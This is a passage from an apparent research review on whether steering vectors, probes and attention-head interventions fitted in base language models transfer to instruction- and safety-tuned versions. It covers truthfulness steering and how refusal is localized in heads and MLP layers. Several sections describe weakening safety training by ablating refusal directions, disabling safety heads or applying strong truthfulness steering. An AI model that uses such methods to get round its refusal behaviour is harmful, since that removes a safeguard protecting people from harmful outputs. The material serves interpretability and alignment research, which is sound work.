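
The false-positive rates do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its precision and recall figures if half of the test cases are positive. In that case

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{recall} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

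This formula reproduces all five accuracies to within 0.05 points, so the even split is almost certainly right.

With an even split, random guessing gets 50%, and every accuracy in the table is below that. F1 is misleading here because a model that always gave the positive answer would score 66.7, higher than Vicuna's 57.17.

Most of Vicuna's accuracy gain with the base model's scores comes from a shift towards one answer. It gave the positive answer in 21% of cases without gates and 70% with them. Replacing a random 63% of its original answers with the positive one would also bring that share to 70%, and would raise accuracy to about 45.8%, because the original answers were usually wrong and the replacements would be right about as often as chance. That accounts for about seven of the 9.6 points gained. The remaining 2.6 points may reflect a better ability to tell the two kinds of answer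 apart.

The gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is only 2.45 points, but it reflects fewer mistakes rather than a shift towards the positive answer. Recall barely changed, and the false-positive rate fell from 43% to 38%.

The paper also points out that Vicuna did better with the base model's scores than with its own. However, the intervention strength $\lambda$ was 6.0 for the base model's scores and 4.5 for Vicuna's own, so the stronger setting may have produced part of the larger shift. Running both sets of scores at both strengths would separate the two effects.

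A score far below 50% is odd on questions with two possible answers, and one possible reason is the format of the model's responses. The paper doesn't explain how responses containing neither answer or both were scored. If they count as wrong, a model that often ignores the required format could score well below chance, and gates could raise its score just by making it follow the format.

Another result in the paper makes this explanation more plausible. On GQA, a set of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-Omni gets 11.4% without gates and 46.9% with gates from base Qwen2.5. Its close relative Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct gets 57.7% without gates and 58.0% with them. The gates probably changed how Omni phrased its answers, since rescaling some of its activations is unlikely to have restored a lost ability to understand images.

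The paper compares TruthProbe's gates with random ones only in models that take image input, and the random gates cover a much wider range. The comparison replaces the whole term $\lambda \tilde S$ with a random number between −1 and 1, which gives gates between 0 and 2. On the same benchmark, TruthProbe's gates ranged only from 1 to 1.2 in one model and from 1 to 1.3 in the other. The random gates lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but changes that large might lower accuracy whichever heads they affected. Shuffling the real scores among the heads of each layer, at the same $\lambda$, would better test whether the scores matter.

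### The share of the gain that survives

When a study reports results for the untouched model, the transferred intervention and the refitted one, the share of the gain that survives transfer is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{transferred}} - s_{\text{untouched}}}{s_{\text{refitted}} - s_{\text{untouched}}}$$

TruthProbe's results for Llama 2-Chat 7B on TruthfulQA allow this calculation because the researchers tried scores from both the chat model and base Llama 2 7B, with a $\lambda$ of 2.5 in each case. GPT-5.1 graded every answer from 0 to 1 for truthfulness and informativeness. The table gives the averages as percentages, with standard deviations over three runs.

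| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 56.40 ± 0.11 | 25.56 ± 0.14 |
| TruthProbe, base model's scores | 56.91 ± 0.69 | 27.00 ± 0.09 |
| TruthProbe, its own scores | 55.38 ± 0.29 | 29.02 ± 0.27 |
| ITI | 57.64 ± 0.52 | 27.84 ± 0.22 |

Using the base model's scores raises informativeness from 25.56 to 27.00, a gain of 1.44 points. Using the chat model's own scores raises it to 29.02, a gain of 3.46 points. The base model's scores therefore produce 42% of the gain from the chat model's own scores.

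The chat model's own scores lowered truthfulness by 1.02 points, while the base model's scores raised it by 0.51, which is less than the standard deviation for that condition. The formula would give −50%, but this figure is meaningless because the chat model's scores produced no gain to calculate a share of.

ITI had the highest truthfulness, although its gain of 1.24 points is small too. It had an advantage because its probes use TruthfulQA itself, whereas the Truth Scores came from HaluEval. The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty in all these results. The models answer deterministically, so the variation between runs comes mainly from the judge and doesn't reflect the limited number of questions.

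The share becomes unstable when gains are small. In another test, the researchers had image-reading models write 500 captions and counted those that mentioned an object missing from the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-Omni, using scores from base Qwen2.5 reduced the count by three and using the model's own scores reduced it by two, a share of 150%. For Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, the reductions were five and 27, a share of 19%. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, with the base model's scores increasing the count by one instead of reducing it by five.

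### A truthfulness vector that carries over

The evidence for vectors is stronger. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed truthfulness vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and used them in two tuned versions. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had only supervised tuning, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through the full tuning process.

Each prompt contained four short statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a fifth for the model to label, such as a claim that a city is in a certain country. Du and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token, in the layer where earlier tests had found the strongest signal. They subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the resulting vector should push the model towards TRUE, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

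To measure this, let $P$ be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE when the statements are false, and $\tilde P$ the same difference after adding the vector. The intervention effect is

$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

If $P$ is −0.8 and the vector raises it to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83. An effect of 1 would mean the model labelled every false statement TRUE with complete confidence. A matching formula is used for the push from TRUE to FALSE. For each kind of statement in the table, the vectors came from the other five kinds.

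| Statements about | SFT model, own vector | SFT model, base vector | Instruct model, own vector | Instruct model, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

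The base model's vector did slightly better than the tuned model's own in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Measured relative to no intervention, its effect was 96% to 106% as large as that of the tuned model's vector. Mistral-7B and its tuned versions gave similar results.

The experiment also tested whether the strength of the intervention transfers, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length (a multiplier of 1) and did not search for a better setting in the tuned model. Both the length and the direction fitted in the base model worked in the tuned model.

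It is less clear that the vector represents the kind of truthfulness that matters for ITI. It comes from the point where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE, so it may partly encode the choice of word. A vector that encoded only this choice would still flip the answers in both models, and testing it on new topics would not reveal this, because every topic used the same two words. ITI has to improve full-sentence answers to open questions, which is harder.

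Probes also transferred. When Du and colleagues used the base model's probe to classify statements from the Instruct model's activations, its accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of the Instruct model's own probe. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) tested transfer from a tuned model to its base, using classifiers that detect false information supplied alongside a question. Classifiers trained on Llama 2-Chat raised the multiple-choice TruthfulQA score of base Llama 2 from 20.6% to 32.3%, and that of Vicuna v1.5, another tuned model, from 27.4% to 37.7%. These results show transfer of detection, because the method filters the model's input rather than steering the model with a vector.

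Truthfulness transferred well, but Du and colleagues found that refusal vectors from the base models mostly failed in the tuned versions of the same Llama models.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2-Chat

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested whether vectors from the Llama 2 base model would steer Llama 2-Chat, its RLHF-tuned version. They covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and the wish to avoid being shut down.

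The steering vector for each behaviour comes from questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. The model runs on every question twice, once with each letter at the end, and the vector is the average difference in the residual stream at the letter. Steering adds this vector in a single layer at every token after the prompt. The method works well when the vector is fitted to the chat model itself. In the 13B version, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 54% to 78%, and subtracting it lowered it to 42%.

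Vectors from the 7B base model also had a substantial effect on the 7B chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15. Panickssery and colleagues plot the effect for each behaviour but give no numbers, so how much of it carries over is unknown. The cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors generally falls in later layers, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. They infer that RLHF changed the representations less in that range.

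The similarity peak supports that inference, but the steering results add little support. The chat model's own vectors also work best around layer 13, so a vector from any source would probably have its largest effect there. Finding where transfer works best would require dividing the base vector's effect by the chat vector's effect in each layer.

### Vectors trained on mathematics

The vectors described so far in this section are differences between averages. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, instead trained their vectors by reinforcement learning. They froze the model's weights, placed a vector of zeros after every layer, and adjusted the vectors to earn rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the whole set from one model to another in the same family. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

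| Tuned model | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Its own vectors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain-text template | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, template with special tokens | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −1% |

The main results, in the first three rows, suggest that the tuned models keep between half and nearly all of the benefit. The last row, from the paper's appendix, shows how much this can depend on the chat template. Base Llama-3.1-8B has no special tokens for marking turns of a conversation, so Sinii and colleagues trained its vectors with a template written in ordinary words. The vectors helped the Instruct model when it used the same template. With a template that used special tokens, they had no effect, although the Instruct model's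 own vectors more than doubled its score.

The Instruct model also scored lower with the plain-text template (3.3) than with the other template (11.8), so some of the apparent transfer may have come from helping the model cope with an unfamiliar format. The two Qwen pairs do not have this problem, because Sinii and colleagues used the same kind of chat template for the base and tuned versions. In practice, people use a chat model with its own template, so the last row is more relevant for Llama.

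Some of what these vectors learn is very simple. In a separate experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt without the vector produced about three quarters of the same gain. The vectors in the transfer test act on every layer, so they may do much more. Even so, a gain that carries over does not necessarily mean that the two models reason in the same way.

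### From the tuned model back to the base

Transferring vectors from a tuned model to its base model is a weaker test of reuse after tuning, but it can show whether the two models share coordinates. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base models.

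Each vector represents a formatting instruction, such as writing in lower case or producing JSON. It is the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without that instruction. The method sets the strength at each token by measuring how far the residual vector already points in the instruction vector's direction, then adding only enough to bring it to the average for prompts that contain the instruction.

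Vectors from the tuned models made both base models follow formatting instructions more often, whether or not the prompt stated the instruction. In the 2B base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that tuned models represent instructions better, which seems reasonable, since tuning trains them to follow instructions.

Sinii and colleagues found the opposite pattern for mathematics. Vectors trained in the Instruct models kept only 28% to 38% of the possible gain when moved to the base models, well below the share kept when vectors moved from base to Instruct. One plausible explanation is that vectors trained in a base model have to supply some of what instruction tuning provides, as well as the mathematical improvement. Vectors trained in an Instruct model would not need to supply what tuning already provides, so they would lack something the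 base model needs.

Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they copied residual vectors for factual statements from one model into the other. The base model's activations almost always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, vectors should carry over more reliably from base to tuned than in reverse, except where tuning has improved the representation, as it may have for formatting instructions.

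### What this leaves open for ITI

All of these vectors enter the residual stream directly, whereas ITI adds its vectors to the outputs of individual heads. Li and colleagues refitted ITI for each model, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses the base model's selected heads and vectors in the tuned model.

The difference may matter less than it first appears. If a researcher copies a base model's vector $v$ into the same head of the tuned model, the tuned model's output matrix converts it into a shift in the residual stream:

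$$\alpha\, O^{\text{tuned}} v = \alpha\, O^{\text{base}} v + \alpha\,(O^{\text{tuned}} - O^{\text{base}})\, v$$

The first term on the right is the shift that the vector caused in the base model. The second is the error from changes in the output matrix. Between Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5, the weights as a whole changed by about 5% of their norm. If the output matrices changed by a similar amount, the error would typically be about 5% of the intended shift. The transferred intervention is then a constant vector added to the residual stream in each edited layer, much like those in the studies above.

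Those studies are encouraging for ITI, but their results may not carry over to its head vectors. A residual vector for truthfulness combines contributions from every earlier head and MLP layer, so it could stay the same after tuning even if the individual contributions changed, as long as their sum didn't. ITI's vectors come from the separate contributions of a few heads, so tuning could change them even if the residual vector stayed the same.

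The interventions also differ in size. Du and colleagues add one vector in one layer, scaled to the natural distance between true and false statements. ITI usually shifts 48 heads by 15 standard deviations each, which takes the model far outside its normal range. Two models that respond similarly to a small intervention can still respond differently to one this large.

Yin and colleagues have already measured two of the three scores needed to test transfer to Llama 2-Chat 7B. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the model scored 33.7% without intervention and 40.0% with ITI fitted to the chat model. The score with heads and vectors from base Llama 2 7B is still missing. If it were 37.5%, transfer would keep 3.8 of the 6.3 points, or 60% of the gain. But 6.3 points is only about 50 questions on the full benchmark of 817, so a single run would give a rough estimate of the share. A larger set of questions,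 or a lineage in which refitted ITI gains more, would allow a more precise estimate.

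## Refusal heads before and after safety training

Refusal is a harder test of transfer than truthfulness because safety training changes refusal behaviour itself. A base model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer most requests of both kinds. A head may therefore respond to harmful requests before safety training but influence refusal only afterwards.

Truthfulness vectors transfer from base models to tuned models, but refusal vectors mostly don't. Tuned models depend on a few attention heads to refuse, though most of the weight changes that make them refuse are in the MLP layers. There is still no direct evidence that these heads played a part in refusal before tuning.

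### Recognising harm and acting on it

An invented example shows what can change. Suppose one head outputs $h = 1$ for a harmful request and $h = 0$ for a harmless one, both before and after safety training. The later layers turn this number into a refusal score,

$$r = w h - 2$$

and the model refuses when $r$ is above zero. In the base model, $w = 1$, so the score is −1 for a harmful request and −2 for a harmless one, and the model answers both. Safety training raises $w$ to 5. The score for a harmful request becomes 3, and the model refuses it.

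A probe on this head would be perfectly accurate in both models, but removing the head would end refusal in the tuned model and change nothing in the base model. To make the model refuse a harmless request, an intervention has to raise $h$ above 2 in the base model but only above 0.4 in the tuned one.

Base models refuse harmful requests much less often than their instruction-tuned versions. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while two models fine-tuned from it, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused 99% and 98%. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", so they may have missed refusals that the base model worded differently.

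The base models seem to have much of what refusal requires, though. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B a prompt containing safety instructions and three example exchanges. Without any safety tuning, both models then answered almost no harmful requests. The highest rate was 5%, for Llama 3 8B on one test set. The experiment covered only harmful requests, so the prompt may have made the models refuse harmless ones too.

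Steering experiments also suggest that the later layers of a base model can produce a refusal when given the right signal. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal vectors from chat models also worked in base models.

### Why refusal vectors transfer less well

Du and colleagues computed refusal vectors the same way as their truthfulness vectors, but from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They tried every layer and token position and kept the vector that worked best. Adding it while the model reads a harmless request should make the model refuse. The table shows what share of 100 harmless requests the tuned models refused, and how large the effect of the base model's vector was relative to that of the tuned model's own vector.

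| Tuned model | No vector (%) | Own vector (%) | Base model's vector (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 75 | 9 | 10% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 37% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The base model's truthfulness vector, by contrast, kept almost all of its effect in the same Llama models. The cosine similarity between base and tuned vectors was also high for truthfulness and very low for refusal.

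Du and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, removing the refusal direction while the models read harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma, removing the base model's direction left most refusals in place, while removing the tuned model's own direction eliminated nearly all of them. In the small Qwen model, the base model's direction was almost as effective as the model's own. This result is closer to a successful transfer than a failed one, although Du and colleagues count Qwen as another failure.

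Tulu-3-8B-SFT is the other exception. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning made the model so prone to refuse that even a poorly matched vector could make it do so, and that later preference training reduced this tendency in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Comparing Tulu-3-8B-SFT with the later stages of its own training would test this explanation better, because Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately, on different data.

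Part of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal may come from how Du and colleagues ran the tests. In the truthfulness test, four worked examples led the base and tuned models to do the same task in the same format. In the refusal test, the tuned models received their official chat templates and the base models received substitutes. The best Llama vectors also came from the fourth-to-last prompt token in the base model but the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The earlier position is probably close to the end of the request, where the vector may mostly represent what the user is asking for. At the last token, the model is about to begin its reply, so the vector may better reflect what the model will do.

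Position can't fully explain why transfer mostly failed, because both Gemma vectors came from the same layer and the last token of the prompt. A fairer comparison would use a prompt like the one from Zhou and colleagues to make the base model refuse, and compute its vector then. If that vector worked after tuning, the original failure would be due to how rarely the base model refuses, not to a change in how the models represent refusal.

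### The heads that tuned models need in order to refuse

Zhou and colleagues provide the main evidence on individual heads. Their score measures how much a model's response to a harmful request changes when they disable one head. If $p(\cdot \mid q)$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token after request $q$, and $p_{-h}(\cdot \mid q)$ gives them with head $h$ disabled, the score is the KL divergence between the two:

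$$\text{score}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

The score measures how much a model's response changes, not refusal itself. Tuned models refuse most harmful requests in similar words, so Zhou and colleagues treat a large change as a move away from refusal. That reasoning doesn't work for base models, which already answer most such requests. A high score for a base model could reflect any change in its response.

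A second version of the score covers a whole set of requests. It is the sum of the angles by which the main directions of variation in the model's final-layer vectors, taken across the set, rotate when a head is disabled.

In Llama 2-Chat 7B, disabling one high-scoring head severely weakened refusal. The effect was smaller in Vicuna 7B v1.5, which refused less reliably to begin with. Most of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2-Chat had almost no effect on refusal. Disabling high-scoring heads only slightly reduced performance on general tasks, which suggests that these heads matter more for refusal than for understanding prompts.

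Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways, by disrupting where a head attends and by shrinking its output. On sets of requests, disrupting attention weakened refusal in Llama 2-Chat much more than shrinking output did. They infer that the heads pick out the harmful content of a request. The two methods' top ten heads barely overlapped in that model.

### What two sibling models can show about their base

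Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna and found a significant overlap between the two models' top ten safety heads. Two random sets of ten heads would share 0.1 heads on average, so two or three shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining shapes the safety heads, since both models come from Llama 2 7B.

That is plausible, but the overlap is indirect evidence about the base model, because neither model compared is the base. The shared heads may already have supported refusal in Llama 2 7B. Or they may have responded to harmful content there without affecting the answer, and each kind of tuning later connected them to refusal. The training data could also have pushed both models in the same direction, since Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which also refuses harmful requests.

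Du and colleagues found that a refusal vector transferred well between two models tuned separately from the same base, while the base's own vector transferred poorly. The vector from Tulu-3-8B-SFT made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, but the vector from their shared base made it refuse only 8%. A researcher who compared only the tuned models and assumed that the base had the same vector would have been wrong. Attention heads could behave differently from vectors, but assuming that a base model has the same refusal heads because its tuned versions share them has the same weakness.

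### Putting base-model attention into an aligned model

In a more direct test, Zhou and colleagues replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of the base model and kept everything else. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the aligned model.

Safety training had therefore made little essential change to the attention weights. The base model's heads could already perform their role in refusal, as long as the rest of the network came from the aligned model. This is better evidence of continuity than the overlap between sibling models, and it fits the finding that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms. It doesn't show that the heads were already producing refusals in the base model. In the invented example, the head's output is the same before and after training, and only the weight $w$ in the later layers changes.

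If the change is mostly outside attention, the MLP layers are the obvious place to look. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, searched for it by copying weights the other way, from an aligned model into its less aligned counterpart. They used two pairs of models:

- RealSafe-R1-7B, which has had safety training, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model it came from.
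- saferlhf_ultra_sft, which has had safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and its counterpart answered, then counted how many of these each hybrid refused. They checked every response by hand.

| Prompts | RealSafe pair, attention copied | RealSafe pair, MLPs copied | Llama pair, attention copied | Llama pair, MLPs copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
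| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| Larger set (100) | 8 | 61 | not tested | not tested |

In every comparison, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. But the hybrid with aligned MLPs also refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts in the larger test, while the hybrid with aligned attention refused 2.

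Neither pair is a clean comparison between a base model and a tuned one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to reason from another model's answers, so the first pair shows the effect of adding safety training to a tuned model. The aligned model in the second pair came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the copied weights include the effects of both Meta's instruction tuning and the later safety training.

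The MLP layers also hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. In the larger test, copying the MLP layers restored 7.6 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers. The MLP layers therefore account for more of the total change, but this result doesn't show that each MLP weight matters more than each attention weight.

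### Whether the two findings conflict

Zhou and colleagues emphasise attention heads and Zong and colleagues emphasise MLP layers, but their weight-swapping experiments largely agree. Both built a hybrid with base-model attention and aligned MLPs. Zhou and colleagues' hybrid was almost as safe as the aligned model. Zong and colleagues' hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts in a larger test, which was harder because it used only prompts on which the two original models disagreed. The hybrids also differed slightly, since Zhou and colleagues kept the aligned model's remaining weights, such as its embeddings, while Zong and colleagues kept those of the less aligned model.

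The results from the larger test can be arranged by the source of each set of weights. Two of the four figures are about 0 and 100 because of how the prompts were selected.

| Refusals out of 100 | Original MLPs | Aligned MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | about 0 | 61 |
| Aligned attention | 8 | about 100 |

Aligned attention adds eight refusals when combined with the original MLPs and up to 39 when combined with aligned MLPs, though some of the 39 may come from the remaining weights. Safety training therefore makes useful changes to attention, but most of them have an effect only when the MLPs have changed too. A study that copied only the attention weights would underestimate the importance of these changes.

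Disabling a head shows whether the finished model depends on it, while copying weights shows where training made the changes that matter. A head can be essential to refusal even if training never altered it, as in the invented example.

The results are consistent with attention heads detecting harmful content and MLP layers turning the detection into a refusal, but they don't establish this. The aligned MLPs might also improve detection by passing better information to heads whose own weights are unchanged. Zong and colleagues say their method locates the relevant weights but doesn't show what they compute. Probing how well the hybrids detect harm would help distinguish the two explanations. If the hybrid with aligned MLPs detected harm no better than the original model but refused much more often, the change would be mainly in how the model responds to harm.

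### How precisely refusal can be located

Zong and colleagues located the change within the network by dividing the MLP layers into blocks of four and copying one block at a time, at each step adding the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were the first block added in all six searches.

However, the lead was small. On TwinPrompt and AdvBench, this block beat the next best by one refusal out of 30 in both pairs. On SGXSTest, it only tied for first, with three refusals in one pair and none in the other. In the larger test, it produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

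Zong and colleagues also copied the first or second half of the network, including both attention and MLP weights, and the results differed between the two model pairs. On AdvBench, copying the second half restored 18 refusals in the RealSafe pair, compared with 10 for the first half. In the Llama pair, copying the first half restored 10 refusals and copying the second half restored none. Which layers matter may therefore depend on the model or its training.

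Adding more aligned weights did not always increase refusals. As Zong and colleagues added blocks in the larger test, refusals rose from 13 to 64 with six of the seven blocks, then fell to 61 with all seven. That drop could easily be noise, since the models sampled their answers at random. The Llama pair's drop from eight refusals to four on SGXSTest is more suggestive, though those numbers are also small.

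### How the training method changes the refusal circuit

The comparisons so far mix different training methods, datasets and developers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, reduced this problem by training the models themselves. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and tuned each in three ways:

- Ordinary supervised tuning.
- Reasoning-augmented tuning, in which the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful.
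- ORPO, which trains the model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one.

The three tuning methods affected behaviour differently. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones, base Llama gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time. The rate fell to 34.3% with supervised tuning, 6.7% with reasoning-augmented tuning and 1.2% with ORPO. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the base model refused 6% of the time, compared with 59.6% with supervised tuning, 42.8% with reasoning-augmented tuning and 34.4% with ORPO.

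In all three model families, supervised tuning, ORPO and reasoning-augmented tuning each produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. The directions from supervised tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented tuning. For Llama and Gemma, directions recomputed from resampled prompts had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the originals, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes. These results support Du and colleagues' finding that tuning changes the refusal direction, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the base model's vectors still worked in the tuned models.

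To find the components involved, they patched outputs from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones and measured the effect on refusal. They did this first for whole layers, then for the MLPs and leading heads in the five layers with the largest effects. The table shows the strongest component in each model, with heads written as layer and index.

| Base model | Supervised tuning | Reasoning-augmented tuning | ORPO |
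|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head (30, 25) | MLP in layer 31 | MLP in layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP in layer 40 | MLP in layer 39 | MLP in layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP in layer 32 | MLP in layer 31 | MLP in layer 32 |

An MLP ranks first in eight of the nine models, which fits the results from copying weights. In the ninth, an attention head ranks first, and it works against refusal. The head does this in all three related Llama models, but its effect is smaller after the other two tuning methods (0.20 and 0.15) than after supervised tuning (0.33).

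The search could easily have missed heads that detect harm, because it examined individual components only in the most influential layers. Those layers were late in the network, where the model is close to producing its answer, but Zhou and colleagues found an important safety head very early in Llama 2-Chat. Searching only late layers would favour components that produce the response, so the search is weak evidence that attention plays only a small part in refusal.

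Some of the rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rank correlation with the original ordering averaged 0.93 after reasoning-augmented tuning, but only 0.45 after supervised tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. In the last two models, many components had similar effects, so the order of the leading ones means little.

The study also used different data for ORPO than for the other methods, so some of the differences between them could come from the data. Supervised and reasoning-augmented tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset.

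### Steering refusal through a single head

Nguyen and colleagues also tried inference-time intervention on one influential head at a time, with little success. In Gemma after ORPO, they tried to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, but the refusal rate rose from 30.8% to 33.2%. Adding a vector to the residual stream in several layers lowered the rate from 31.6% to 20.4%. In Llama after supervised tuning, intervening on head (30, 25) made the model repeat a single token.

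These results are weak evidence about whether head interventions can steer refusal. ITI normally uses dozens of heads, but Nguyen and colleagues used only one. The Llama implementation may also have been faulty, because the model sometimes repeated the prompt even at a strength of zero, when the intervention should have no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also fitted the vectors in the tuned models, so they did not test transfer from base models.

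In the residual-stream experiments on Llama, an intervention strength of 5 lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions in all three tuned models. Accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% in the model with supervised tuning, from 31.5% to 24.5% in the one with reasoning-augmented tuning, and from 28.5% to 11.5% in the one with ORPO. The same strength may therefore do much more damage in one model than in another, even when both have the same base.

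### Heads shared by truthfulness and refusal

Interventions meant to improve truthfulness can also weaken refusal. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, applied ITI and another truthfulness method, TruthX, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods made the model more truthful but also made it answer more harmful requests.

The model was also steered in the opposite direction to a vector trained to make it hallucinate. At a moderate strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, while the share of harmful requests answered on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. At the highest strength, accuracy reached 26.1%, but the model answered most of the harmful requests.

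To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much each head favours a wrong answer over a right one. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and $P_{-h}$ is the probability without head $h$, the head's influence is

$$C_h = \log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P_{-h}(\text{wrong})} - \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P_{-h}(\text{right})}$$

A positive value means that the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers used the same kind of comparison between refusals and harmful answers to find refusal heads, and report a notable overlap between the two groups. Interfering with 20 of the shared heads weakened refusal, but the researchers also increased the relative contribution of other heads in that test, so the shared heads may not account for the whole effect.

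Mahmoud and colleagues call the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct their "base model", but it has already had instruction and safety training. The overlap between refusal and truthfulness heads in this one tuned model doesn't show whether the same heads were involved in both behaviours before tuning, or whether safety training caused heads that already affected truthfulness to affect refusal too.

The two behaviours may be separable even when they share a head, because one head's output can carry different information in different directions. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to isolate the features for refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions while blocking changes along those features. The model answered 0.58% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 2.88% after ordinary low-rank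 fine-tuning, and did slightly better on the common-sense questions. The difference in harmful answers is only about 12 prompts, but it suggests that training can change the shared heads and still preserve refusal.

Because of the shared heads, a truthfulness intervention fitted in a base model could make the tuned model more truthful but also weaken its safety training. Tests on the base model would probably miss this, because a model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests has little room to refuse less. Researchers therefore need to measure both refusal and truthfulness in the tuned model.

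## Conditions under which transfer fails

Vectors from a base model worked in some tuned models and failed in others. A failure can come from the tuned model's input format, a change in the scale of its activations, or the amount or kind of further training. These causes affect measurements differently, so an experimenter can often tell which one is responsible.

### How a chat template changes a head's output

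A chat template adds tokens to the input, and some heads attend to them heavily. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in an image generator, each template token drew 6.4 times as much attention as each prompt token.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the rest of the text gets less attention when the template gets more. Suppose the template tokens take a share $t$ of a head's attention and the other tokens keep their relative weights. The head's output changes from $z$ to

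$$z' = (1-t)\,z + t\,u$$

where $u$ is the weighted average of the template tokens' value vectors. If $u$ is the same for true and false answers, the difference between the head's average outputs on the two shrinks by the share $t$. With $t$ at 0.3, the difference is 70% of its former size, and so is the spread, although no weight has changed. The formula is only a rough guide in deeper layers, because template tokens placed after an answer can themselves pick up information about it.

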